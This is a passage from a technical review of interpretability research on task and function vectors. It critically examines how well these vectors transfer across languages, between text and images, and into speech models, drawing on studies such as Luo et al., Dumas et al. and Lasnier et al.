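Results from ordinary prompts, without task vectors, show how much the language of the examples matters. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six models of up to 4 billion parameters with four demonstrations in one language and a query in another. The tests covered seven tasks, such as topic classification and school mathematics, in up to 18 languages, using parallel datasets with the same items translated into each language.

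The language of the examples matters, but matching it to the query's language often isn't the best choice. Examples in the query's own language gave the best result in only about 24% of cases, though chance alone would produce about 9% with 7 to 18 languages per task. English was the worst source in about 16% of cases. The most helpful examples tended to be in languages with little training data and non-Latin scripts, such as Telugu and Bengali.

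Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, kept the examples in English and changed their language inside the model instead. They ran the model on parallel prompts in English and in a target language $L$, averaged the residual stream over all tokens, and took the mean difference at one layer:

$$v_L = \operatorname*{mean}_i \left( h_i^{L} - h_i^{\text{EN}} \right)$$

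This is a language vector and not a task vector. The prompt still has six English demonstrations that specify the task, followed by a question in the target language. Adding $v_L$ to the demonstrations, or in some cases to other parts of the prompt, is meant to make the model process the examples as if they were in that language. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics problems in 12 languages for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B:

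| Vector added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| The query's own language | 65.9% |
| The most similar language | 63.6% |
| Random direction of equal length | 62.4% |
| The least similar language | 62.1% |
| None, but with example questions in the query's language | 68.2% |

The vector for the right language recovered about two thirds of the benefit of having the example questions in that language. But a random vector also gained 1.4 of the 4.9 points. Some random vectors will help because, for each language, Kirtane and Huang tried up to 96 combinations of layer, strength and position on validation questions and kept a setting only if it beat the baseline there.

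The remaining 3.4 points are reasonable evidence that the direction matters. The advantage of a similar language over a random direction is much weaker evidence. The percentages imply 84 test questions per language, so a 1.2-point difference is about 12 questions out of 1,000.

On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the random control did even better. Accuracy was 61.4% without a vector, 64.3% with the right one and 63.4% with a random one, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the language at all. (The random vectors in this test weren't matched in length, which makes the comparison less clean.)

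### Emotion labels in five languages

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests task vectors while varying the languages of both the examples and the query. The model reads a sentence in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and names the emotions it expresses, such as anger, fear or joy. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. It combines, for each emotion, the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of true cases the model found, then averages across emotions.

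Xue and colleagues extracted function vectors from prompts with five demonstrations in one language and added them to zero-shot prompts with a sentence in the same or another language. A *clean* prompt described the task and listed the possible emotions. A *misleading* prompt left out the description and listed colours and nations as well as emotions, so the model had to work out which list to use. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba:

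| Prompt and source of the vector | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading, no vector | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Misleading, same language | 48.6 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 54.0 | 64.6 |
| Misleading, other four languages | 45.4–50.2 | 36.2–39.2 | 40.7–42.7 | 49.4–53.9 | 57.8–60.3 |
| Clean, no vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Clean, same language | 53.7 | 41.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 | 74.5 |
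| Clean, other four languages | 50.5–54.4 | 41.3–44.1 | 43.3–44.2 | 60.3–62.4 | 70.7–72.4 |

The source language made little difference. On German sentences with misleading prompts, the vector from German examples was the worst of the five. Scores varied more by source language with Llama 3.1 8B. With misleading prompts, its Russian vectors gave the best scores in all five languages. On Russian sentences they scored 59.0, against 46.7 for English vectors, though results also varied a lot between runs.

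Xue and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture task information that doesn't depend on language, but the prompts limit the scope of this conclusion. In the sample prompt for a German sentence, only the sentence is in German, while the headings and labels are in English. The model always answers in English, so the experiment can't show whether the vector determines the language of the answer.

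The English labels also make the task easier for the vector. The misleading prompt already contains the words "anger", "fear" and "joy", so the vector only has to indicate which of the three lists to use. Without a vector, Qwen3-8B answered "yellow" for a sentence labelled "fear". A vector that only raised the probability of half a dozen English emotion words would prevent this error, and the model could then use the sentence to choose among them. The word-list hypothesis failed for antonyms because almost any word can be an answer, but it is a serious possibility here. Rebuilding the vector from its most probable decoded words, as Todd and colleagues did, would test whether such a list is enough.

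The vector may also have improved scores on clean prompts simply by making the model begin its answer with a label. In the zero-shot tests, Xue and colleagues scored only the first token the model generated. Without a vector, the model sometimes began with something other than a label, as when it answered a misleading prompt with "The man". A vector that corrected this would raise the score even if it contained no information about emotions.

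To explain the transfer, Xue and colleagues compare the vectors from different languages. The cosine similarities are 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B, but they don't compare these vectors with any from a different task. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of prompt. The models and heads differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the 70B result shows that a shared template can produce similarities this high. A vector for labelling topics in the same layout would be a good baseline.

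Xue and colleagues also added the vectors to prompts that already had five demonstrations. They report consistent gains, but scores rose in only 21 of the 25 language combinations and fell in the other four. With German sentences, for example, the score fell from 45.3 to 44.3 when the examples were Chinese and from 44.9 to 43.2 when they were Russian. The median change across all combinations was a gain of 1.6 points. The falls and several of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

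Without vectors, German sentences scored 64.1 with German examples and only 44.9 to 53.3 with examples in the other languages. In clean zero-shot prompts, every vector, including the one from German examples, gave a score of 41 to 44 on German sentences. So the German vector didn't carry over everything useful in the German examples.

The German result may not be due to the language itself. The five datasets differ in size and don't appear to be translations of each other, so German examples could also show how the German annotators used the labels. Philippy and colleagues used parallel data, which avoid this problem, and found that the advantage of matching languages was much less reliable.

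This is good evidence that one vector can work on sentences in several languages, but much weaker evidence that the vector represents the task of recognising emotions.

### Translation vectors that promote many languages

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, studied word translation, where the language of the answer is part of the task. They extracted function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere. They added each vector to zero-shot prompts with 120 other English words and looked up the correct translations in ten languages.

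They measured the rank of each translation's first token among all the tokens the model could produce next, where rank 1 is the most probable. The vectors improved the average rank in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which none of the vectors came from. The gains were largest for languages whose translations had ranked lowest without the vector, and were concentrated in the middle layers.

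A token's rank can improve without the model's answer improving. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token can move from rank 10,000 to 5,000 and still be far from the model's first choice. Averaging makes the problem worse. If nine of ten translations stay at rank 2 and the tenth makes that move, the average rank improves by 500 places, although the model's answer is wrong for all ten words before and after.

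The rank could improve without any translation. A vector that raised the probability of every non-English token would move up the right French and Japanese words along with the wrong ones. To rule this out, one could check the ranks of foreign translations of a different English word.

The tokens that gained the most probability suggest that more than this is happening. For "fridge", Gemma 2 2B promoted the Spanish "refrigerador", the French "réfrigérateur" and the German "Kühlschrank", among others. The vector's effect must therefore depend on the query's meaning. But the model also promoted English words, such as "ladle", "shovel" and "teaspoon" alongside "cuchara" and "cuillère" for "spoon", and "laptop" for "notebook". The effect looks more like a push towards words of similar meaning in any language than like translation.

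Laiyk and colleagues describe this as a largely language-agnostic translation signal. That may be right, but it also means that the vector has lost part of the task, because demonstrations that pair English words with French ones specify French. For "password", the largest gain in Gemma 2 2B was for the Italian "parola", although Italian wasn't one of the three source languages. In Llama 3.2 3B, the Spanish "contraseña" gained 21 percentage points for the same word, and no other listed translation gained more than half a point. So the vector sometimes strongly favours one language, but not always the one in the demonstrations.

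This loss doesn't occur in every model. The 2023 English-to-French vector from GPT-J often produced the right French word and sometimes made the model continue in French, so it must have carried a good deal of information about the output language.

The three translation directions also had most of their top ten attention heads in common: six in Tiny Aya, seven in the Llama model and eight in the Gemma model. The right comparison for these numbers is the overlap between translation and other tasks, not chance, which would produce almost none. Todd and colleagues found much the same top heads for quite different tasks, so an English-to-French vector might share as many heads with an antonym vector as with an English-to-German one.

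Laiyk and colleagues then removed each vector's direction from the residual stream. This lowered the rank of the correct translations, both in the target language the vector came from and in others, so the models were using something along that direction.

To check that the damage was specific to translation, they ran the altered models on 11 benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. They report changes of at most 1 to 2 points, although Gemma 2 2B fell 3 points, from 73% to 70%, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. But none of the benchmarks tests one-word antonyms, synonyms or plurals. If the direction encodes something like "give a related word", removing it would harm those tasks too, and these benchmarks wouldn't show that harm.

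### Where the language of the answer comes from

In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching to find out when a model settles on the language of its answer. They gave Llama 2 7B two word-translation prompts that differed in everything except layout. A source prompt might have five examples of German-to-Italian translation and end with the German word for "book". The target prompt would then have French-to-Chinese examples and end with the French word for "lemon". They copied the residual stream at the last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts:

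| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Patching the early layers changed nothing. Patching the middle layers changed the output language but not the word being translated, and patching from about layer 17 onward changed both. The model therefore determines the output language a few layers before it brings in the word to translate.

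The activation from layers 12 to 16 is in effect a hidden-state task vector. It came from prompts with German inputs and worked on a French word, so the query's language hardly mattered. It also produced Italian although all the examples in the target prompt had Chinese answers, so the vector overrode the prompt in determining the answer's language. The experiment doesn't show that the vector carries the instruction to translate, because both prompts were translation prompts and patching can't detect what they have in common.

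Dumas and colleagues then asked whether the *meaning* of the query word has a form that doesn't depend on language. Suppose the model represents a concept $C$ in language $i$ as a sum $z_C + z_i$. Averaging over $k$ languages keeps the concept and blurs the language:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (z_C + z_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

To test whether a model represents concepts separately from language, researchers averaged its activations for "book" over prompts in five input languages and patched the average in at the position of the French word for "lemon". If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be an incoherent mixture. Instead, the model gave the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when the activation came from a single language. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not help in this way. Averaging across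 languages also helped in other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, which weakens this test. A fifth of the average came from the Chinese word itself, which the model could have copied. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Dumas and colleagues patched averaged activations into prompts that asked for a definition. For definitions in English and French, the averages left out the language of the answer, and the definitions were still slightly better than those produced with activations from a single language.

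These results concern the meanings of simple, mostly concrete words, not relations such as "opposite of", but they make transfer between languages easier to understand. If "clean" and "propre" produce similar activations in the middle layers, a single procedure in the later layers could find the opposite of either word, and one vector could trigger that procedure for both.

### Separate heads for language and meaning

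Most work on task vectors uses single words. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) studies the translation of whole sentences between English and ten other languages, in both directions. It splits the task into writing in the right language and preserving the meaning, and designs a separate type of corrupted prompt for each.

To find *language heads*, they kept the example sentences but replaced each translation with a correct one in some other language, so the examples still showed translation but no longer agreed on a target language. To find *translation heads*, they kept the target language but replaced each translation with an unrelated sentence. In both cases, they measured how much each head's average output from correct prompts raised the log probability of the correct next token.

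A sentence has many tokens, so they also had to choose where to measure. Given the correct prompt $c$, the corrupted prompt $\tilde c$ and the translation so far $y_{<i}$, they chose the position where the model's predictions differed most:

$$i^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_i \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \tilde c, y_{<i})\big)$$

In practice, the first token of the translation usually identified much the same heads.

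Fewer than 1% of the heads had a large effect on either part of the task, and they were mostly the same for all 20 directions. The sets for the two parts were largely separate. The lists of the top 5% of heads for each part shared about 23% of their heads (a Jaccard index of 0.13), compared with 5% for random lists.

Lasnier and colleagues then added the average outputs of both sets to prompts that contained only the sentence to translate. When each set contained about 1% of the model's heads, Gemma 3 12B translated roughly as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Using only one set gave poor results. *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) had earlier used one vector for each language pair, which reduced answers in the wrong language in one test but did not improve translation quality.

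The transfer test mixed vectors from different translation directions, for example by combining language heads from English-to-French prompts with translation heads from English-to-Hindi prompts. The source of the translation heads made little difference to the quality of the French, although vectors from Wolof, a West African language that the models handle badly, worked less well. So the part of the vector that preserves meaning transfers between languages, while the part that sets the output language transfers only to tasks with the same target language.

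The vectors' geometry is consistent with this. Outputs of the strongest translation head had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 across most directions. Outputs of the strongest language head were similar mainly when the target language was the same, with a few exceptions such as Spanish and Portuguese. The baseline similarity, computed from the same head's output on ordinary web text, was close to 0. Like the comparison by Xue and colleagues, this one doesn't rule out an effect of the shared question-and-answer layout. But the argument doesn't depend on the cosines, because the mixed vectors worked.

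Lasnier and colleagues also decoded the vectors into words. The language head gave "French" and "Quebec" for French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenyan" for Swahili. The translation head gave unrelated fragments in many scripts, and these were much the same across languages.

When the model translated out of English, disabling 1% of the language heads made it switch between several languages within a sentence instead of staying in the target language. When it translated into English, its answers stayed in English whichever heads were disabled, but disabling translation heads made the translations much worse. The model seems to default to English and to need the language heads mainly to produce other languages.

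### A general signal for a foreign language

Function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French answers almost as strongly as those from French prompts. Opiełka and colleagues therefore suggest that these vectors carry a general signal for translation or a foreign language, rather than for a specific language.

Laiyk and colleagues' translation vectors partly fit this idea. Their zero-shot prompts don't indicate any foreign language, and without that information a general signal should promote several languages at once. But Opiełka and colleagues found the general signal negligible in the two smaller models they tested, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, while Laiyk and colleagues found their effect in models less than half that size. English-to-French translation also requires switching out of English, whereas French antonym pairs never involve a change of language. The emotion labels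 don't help decide the matter, since every answer is in English.

Other results show that models also have signals for particular languages. In the patching experiment by Dumas and colleagues, the model switched its answer to Italian even though all the examples in the target prompt had Chinese answers. A general foreign-language signal would have left the answer in Chinese. The language heads that Lasnier and colleagues found also wrote quite different vectors for most target languages.

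The difference may come from how researchers choose the heads. The standard recipe for function vectors corrupts a prompt by shuffling its answers. French answers stay French, so patching in a head that encodes "French" adds nothing and the head gets a low score. Lasnier and colleagues used almost the same corruption to find *translation* heads. They needed a different corruption, with answers in several languages, to find the language heads. A function vector can therefore lack precise information about the language even though the model has it.

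This explanation is incomplete, because the same recipe with the same kind of corruption gave a French-producing vector in GPT-J. The heads it selects must therefore sometimes also carry language information. A direct test would select heads in one model using each kind of corrupted prompt, then compare the resulting vectors on the same zero-shot queries. If the explanation is right, adding the language heads should turn a vector that promotes translations in many languages into one that mostly promotes French.

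The sentences that switched between languages are further evidence that the language heads are not the only source of information about the output language. If they were, disabling them should have returned the model to English, its default. Instead, the model mixed several languages, as one would expect if it kept a general signal to switch out of English but lost the information about which language to use. This evidence is only suggestive, because the prompts in that test also named the target language and damaged models can produce mixed text for other reasons.

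## Transfer between text and images

French and English prompts both consist of words, but the word "Greece" and a picture of the Greek flag share no surface features. A task vector that works on both therefore can't depend on the vocabulary of its source prompt. It could still depend on the prompt's format, because in most of these experiments the model gives a short text answer after a colon, whether the question is a word or a picture.

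A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. In the usual design, an image encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, and an adapter converts these vectors to the dimension of the language model's residual stream. The language model then processes them as tokens alongside the words of the prompt. This design is called late fusion because developers train the encoder and the language model separately before connecting them. In early fusion, a single transformer is trained on both images and text from the start.

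In 2024, Hojel and colleagues found task vectors in computer-vision models (*Finding Visual Task Vectors*). The same year, Huang and colleagues used them in vision-language models to replace prompts that would contain too many examples to fit (*Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*). In Qwen-VL, for instance, each image takes up 256 tokens and a prompt can have at most 8,192, so it can't hold more than 32 images. *Where and What Matters* (2025) chooses more carefully where to insert the vectors, and did better than Huang and colleagues' method on five benchmarks. This line of work aims to shorten prompts, and doesn't test whether a vector from text works on images.

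### Text examples applied to pictures

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) ran that test in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, first posted in 2024. They used six tasks: naming a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and the colour or flavour of a fruit or vegetable. The model is given the name of the country, animal or food in the text version, and a flag or a picture in the image version.

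The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 use late fusion, and Mantis-Fuyu uses early fusion. LLaVA can't learn from image examples, so it was tested only with text examples.

Following the method of Hendel and colleagues, they copied the hidden state at the last colon after five text pairs, such as "Greece" and "Athens", and patched it into a run on a picture alone. For each model they used the layer with the best average accuracy on separate validation examples. An answer counts as correct if its first token matches. The table gives average accuracy on image queries over the six tasks:

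| Source of the task | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (picture only) | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Text examples as a vector | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| Image examples as a vector | – | 20% | 31% |

The vectors from text examples scored much higher than the 14% that a model would get by always giving the most common answer from the examples. The same kind of picture also led to different answers depending on the vector. When shown flags, Idefics2 named the right capital 61% of the time with one vector and the right currency 40% of the time with another. Vectors that only made the model answer in one word couldn't have caused this difference.

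The text examples worked 14 to 33 points better as a vector than in the prompt. With the examples in the prompt, the models often described the picture or repeated their input instead of doing the task. Patching shows that the state at the last colon of the examples contained enough to specify the task, but the models mostly failed to apply it to a picture that came afterwards. The vector's better results therefore don't mean that it contains more than the examples do.

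Luo and colleagues also stress that text examples work better than image examples. For Idefics2, this result depends on a single task, giving the word for a young animal, where the vector from text examples was correct 62% of the time and image examples in the prompt only 12%. Over the other five tasks, the vector from text examples averaged 48% and image examples in the prompt 49%.

Some tasks provide little evidence of transfer. In LLaVA, the vectors for flavours and young animals did no better than always giving the most common answer. Tasks with many possible answers provide stronger evidence. For capitals and Latin names, the most common answer is almost never right, yet the vectors reached 26 to 61% accuracy across the three models.

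### From pictures to text

In an appendix, Luo and colleagues tested every combination of source and query:

| Examples → query | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text → text | 59% | 34% | 65% |
| Text → image | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Image → text | – | 25% | 42% |
| Image → image | – | 20% | 31% |

Task vectors from image examples work on text queries, but less well than vectors from text examples. They also do worse on image queries, so the gap on text queries is not by itself evidence of a failure of invariance. In Idefics2, using image examples instead of text examples lowers the score by 23 points on text queries and 20 points on image queries.

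A better test of invariance is whether matching the two modalities helps. In Idefics2, the two matched combinations average 48% and the two mixed ones 46.5%. In Mantis-Fuyu, the averages are 27% and 28%. Matching therefore makes almost no difference on average, and the losses seem to come from images being harder to use in either role. This is some of the clearest evidence in the study that the vector doesn't depend on modality.

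Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples are harder to learn from because the model first has to recognise what they show. For example, it has to identify which country a flag belongs to before it can work out that the answer is the country's currency. If so, image examples should have an advantage when the *text* is harder to recognise. They give a few selected cases, without accuracy figures, where this seems to happen. The queries describe a company logo, a cartoon character or an internet meme in words. Vectors from image examples led to the right answer, while examples in the prompt often led to a wrong one.

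*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) gives another reason why image examples might produce weaker vectors. In a randomly chosen prompt with four demonstrations, only a few attention heads at the last token attended noticeably to the demonstrations, and they attended less to the images than to the text.

### Questions about photographs

In the six main tasks, the model mostly has to give a fact about the object in the picture. Luo and colleagues also built three tasks from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. In these, the model has to identify the kind of food in a photograph, the colour of a man's shirt, or what a man is holding. The prompts left out the question, so the model had to infer it from the examples. The text examples used detailed descriptions of the photographs written by another model.

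In Idefics2, the vector from text examples averaged 69%, compared with 63% for text examples in the prompt, 52% for image examples in the prompt and 36% for a vector from image examples. Text examples in the prompt worked far better here than on the main tasks, so models can sometimes apply them to images.

To say what a man is holding, the model has to find a particular part of the photograph, not just recognise the main object and recall a fact about it. A vector derived from descriptions must therefore be able to specify what to look for in an image. But Luo and colleagues don't report how often always giving the most common answer would be right, which matters for questions with few likely answers, such as the shirt's colour.

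### Vectors from text-only models

LLaVA and Idefics2 began as the text-only models Vicuna and Mistral. As a stricter test, Luo and colleagues extracted vectors from Vicuna and Mistral and patched them into the vision-language models while those models processed images. Accuracy was 37% in LLaVA and 52% in Idefics2, slightly higher than with the vision-language models' own vectors. A vector from a model that has never processed an image can't contain anything specific to images, so the vision-language model must supply everything visual.

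Vectors for the same task had cosine similarities of 0.95 between Vicuna and LLaVA and 0.89 between Mistral and Idefics2. Mismatched pairs still averaged 0.58, probably in part because all the prompts had the same layout. The high similarity isn't very surprising, since each vision-language model started with the weights of its text-only version, but it shows that further training on images preserved the vectors. This inheritance could explain why images and text share task vectors in LLaVA and Idefics2, but not the transfer in Mantis-Fuyu, which learned from images and text together from the start.

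Later studies transferred other kinds of vectors in the same way. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations on words that express a spatial relation or a number and subtracted the average on other words in the same sentences. They extracted these vectors from text-only models and added them to the corresponding vision-language models. Accuracy on spatial relations in images rose by up to 7.3 points, from 76.0% to 83.3% in a 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2, and counting accuracy rose by up to 3.3 points. The percentages imply about 150 questions per test, so the largest gain is about 11 questions. The vectors represent a topic such as "spatial relations", and the prompt still contained the question.

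*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) computed vectors as the difference between a model's activations on an answer with and without the reasoning that leads to it. Vectors from text-only models raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.6% to 68.3% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8% to 69.0% in InternVL2.5. Vectors from the vision-language models raised it to 67.5% and 68.3%, respectively.

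Three of those benchmarks contain no images. On the other three, the text-only model's vector raised Qwen2.5-VL's average by only 0.8 points, and the vision-language model's own vector did about as well. The evidence for transfer to images is therefore weaker than the overall averages suggest.

### From text to speech

Similar transfer happens in models that process speech. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for step-by-step reasoning from 100 written mathematics problems, with and without a cue to reason. They added it to four audio-language models answering spoken questions that already included the cue. The text vector raised average accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for a vector from spoken versions of the same problems. However, the spoken version did better in two of the four models, and the comparison did not include a random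 vector of equal length.

In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) compared a transcription vector with a random one. They computed the transcription vector by averaging a model's activations on instructions to transcribe a recording and subtracting the average on instructions for other tasks, such as summarising or translating it. They then gave the model recordings with no instruction. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate was 240% without a vector, 197% with a random vector and 8% with the transcription vector. Word error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100% when a model writes a lot of extra text.

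The vector clearly specified the task, but both its source prompts and the test prompts contained audio. Baroudi and colleagues transferred a second vector from text to speech. They extracted it from written prompts asking for translations into Arabic, Hindi or Russian, and used it to make models transcribe speech in the right alphabet. In Phi-4-Multimodal, it reduced the character error rate for Russian from 91% to 62%, mostly by correcting the alphabet, but slightly raised the rate for Arabic. In Qwen2-Audio, it reduced the rate for Arabic from 46% to 41% and left Russian almost unchanged.

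### Instructions, averages and conflicting tasks

Luo and colleagues also extracted vectors from written instructions, such as "The capital city of the country:", and patched them onto pictures in Idefics2. When scoring disregarded capitalization, which is hard to specify in an instruction, these vectors worked about as well as vectors from five text examples. Two swaps of neighbouring letters in the instructions lowered average accuracy only from 39% to 35%.

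Averaging the instruction vector and the vector from five examples improved accuracy by 18% over the examples alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task in general terms while the examples clarify the form of the answer. A shared component could also explain the gain, as it could for the sums that Davidson and colleagues tested on text. With $r$ for the relation, and $d$ and $i$ for the parts specific to examples and instructions, the average is

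$$\frac{(r + d) + (r + i)}{2} = r + \frac{d + i}{2}$$

Averaging keeps the relation at full strength and halves the other two parts. Since it doesn't double the relation, as summing would, a stronger relation can't explain the improvement.

A further test put the vector in conflict with the prompt. The model received an image and a question, and Luo and colleagues patched in the vector from a different instruction. For comparison, they put that instruction in the system prompt, a general instruction that comes before the question. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged whether the answer attempted the new task:

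| Type of task | Original question only | New task in the system prompt | New task as a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the image | 10% | 9% | 36% |
| Answer format | 15% | 49% | 59% |
| Creative writing | 8% | 6% | 65% |
| Questions needing outside knowledge | 15% | 15% | 42% |

The vector had a clear effect, but more than half the time it failed to switch the task in the two sets of questions. In the text-only tests by Hendel and colleagues, an injected vector produced correct answers to the new task in 77 to 95% of cases. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. Answers here also counted as successes even if they were wrong or attempted both tasks, so the real gap could be larger.

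### Three phases across the layers

Luo and colleagues decoded the residual stream at the last colon in every layer of Idefics2 to see how the model gets from examples to an answer. In about the first 50% of the layers, the result was a token that stands for the colon itself. In the next 40%, it was a word that describes the task, such as "headquarters" for capitals or "species" for Latin names. In the last 10%, it was the answer. The pattern was similar for text and image examples.

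The phases are less distinct than they sound. Luo and colleagues compared the probabilities of only three tokens, one each for the colon, the task and the answer, and scaled them to add up to 1. One token can therefore have the largest share even if the model gives all three a very low probability.

The middle layers also yield different kinds of words. For currencies, the vectors from both text and image examples decoded to "currency". For food colours, the vector from text examples decoded to "yellow", "pink" and "green", which are possible answers. This fits the idea of a list of answer words, at least for this task. For flavours, the vector from text examples decoded to "flavor" and "taste", but the one from image examples decoded to "yes", "none" and "anger", so image examples seem to specify this task poorly.

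In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, the vectors cluster by task, with text and image sources mixed together, although the two food tasks overlap. In a similar plot, the activations for the example inputs cluster by modality. Because t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, the plots don't show how much of each vector depends on modality.

### Recognising the object first

A simple explanation fits all of this. The model may turn a picture of the Greek flag into something close to its representation of the word "Greece", and then find the capital as it would for text. The vector would need to trigger only the second step. Dumas and colleagues' results suggested a similar explanation for transfer between languages.

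In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for such a division. They gave three models the same five tasks in text and images, such as counting the bananas in a written list or a picture. For each version, they found a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then divided each circuit into three parts, which process the list or picture, the question, and the final token.

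Replacing the part of one circuit that processes the question or the final token with the corresponding part of the other kept performance high. Exchanging the parts that process the list and the picture reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components. So the models process text and pictures differently at first, but the later steps are largely interchangeable.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that activations for a picture grow more similar to those for the matching text in later layers, but by then much of the picture's information has already moved to other tokens. When they copied the picture's later activations back into earlier layers, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text. But on questions about people and landmarks, the closest to Luo and colleagues' tasks, it rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. This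 delay may therefore explain only a small part of why such tasks are harder with pictures.

If images and text lead to the same later steps, a single vector should work for both, whether it holds the relation or only triggers a procedure for finding the answer. The six main tasks are also among those where a list of likely answers most easily explains the vector's effect. In GPT-J, such a list accounted for most of the effect on capitals but little of the effect on antonyms, so transfer to images on a task like antonyms would be much harder to explain this way.

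### Shared vectors and different heads

Luo and colleagues conclude that examples and instructions lead to similar task vectors, yet Davidson and colleagues found that the two mostly involve different heads. These findings don't contradict each other, because the first concerns the whole residual stream and the second the heads that write to it. Suppose head 1 writes the relation $r$ after examples, and head 2 writes the same $r$ after an instruction. With everything else in the stream written as $b$, the two hidden states are

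$$h_{\text{examples}} = b + a_1 = b + r, \qquad h_{\text{instruction}} = b + a_2 = b + r$$

The hidden states are identical even though the lists of important heads don't overlap. Researchers can't tell which head produced $r$ by copying the hidden state, or tell that both heads produced the same output by comparing the lists. Later layers could also convert different outputs from the two heads into a common form before the researchers copy the state.

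Nikankin and colleagues compared the circuits for text and images. The two circuits shared only 18% of their components on average, after correction for chance. The overlap was 12% for the question and 38% for the final token, even though these parts were interchangeable.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger overlap in SpiritLM, a model that processes text and speech. Of the 50 strongest induction heads for each modality, 25 were the same. When the model was tested on reading text aloud after a few demonstrations, disabling only the 25 heads specific to speech reduced performance about as much as disabling all 50 speech heads. The researchers didn't extract task vectors, so the result shows only that models can use partly separate heads for the two modalities.

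The different methods are only part of the explanation, because Luo and colleagues' vectors from examples and instructions also differ from each other. The vector from the currency instruction decoded to symbols and meaningless fragments, while the one from examples decoded to "currency" and "dollar". Averaging the two kinds of vector would also achieve nothing if they were identical. To find out how much is shared, researchers would have to compare the hidden states and the heads in one model, using the same tasks and prompts.

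### Vectors for visual relations

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, studied relations that the model has to read from an image, such as "above" or "holding". Each of four demonstrations contained an image, the name of one object in it and the name of a second object in that relation to the first. The model then saw a new image with one object named, and had to name the other. In OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, both with 4 billion parameters, the researchers built a function vector for each relation from the ten heads with the largest average indirect effects.

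The study doesn't test transfer between text and images, because its source and test prompts all contain both an image and words. It does test a change of visual format in OpenFlamingo, where vectors from artificial scenes of pasted objects worked about as well on photographs as vectors from the photographs themselves. This may be weak evidence about the relations, since OpenFlamingo's vectors for different relations were very similar. Even "above" and "below" had a cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.01 in Qwen3-VL. Testing a relation with another relation's vector would show whether the vector has to match the relation.

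The ordinary vectors were also weak. Each artificial scene contained five objects besides the named one, so picking one of them at random would be right 20% of the time. On scenes with objects that hadn't appeared in the extraction prompts, Qwen3-VL scored 21.3% with four demonstrations and 23.3% with a function vector. Fu and colleagues then adjusted each vector using 1,000 labelled examples, keeping the model's weights fixed, and accuracy rose to 72.2%. So some vectors can make the model identify these relations, but the demonstrations alone didn't produce good ones.

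They also combined vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to handle diagonal relations such as "above and to the right". One example pair, $x_1$ and $y_1$, determined the weight of each relation's vector $v_t$:

$$v = \sum_t w_t v_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}$$

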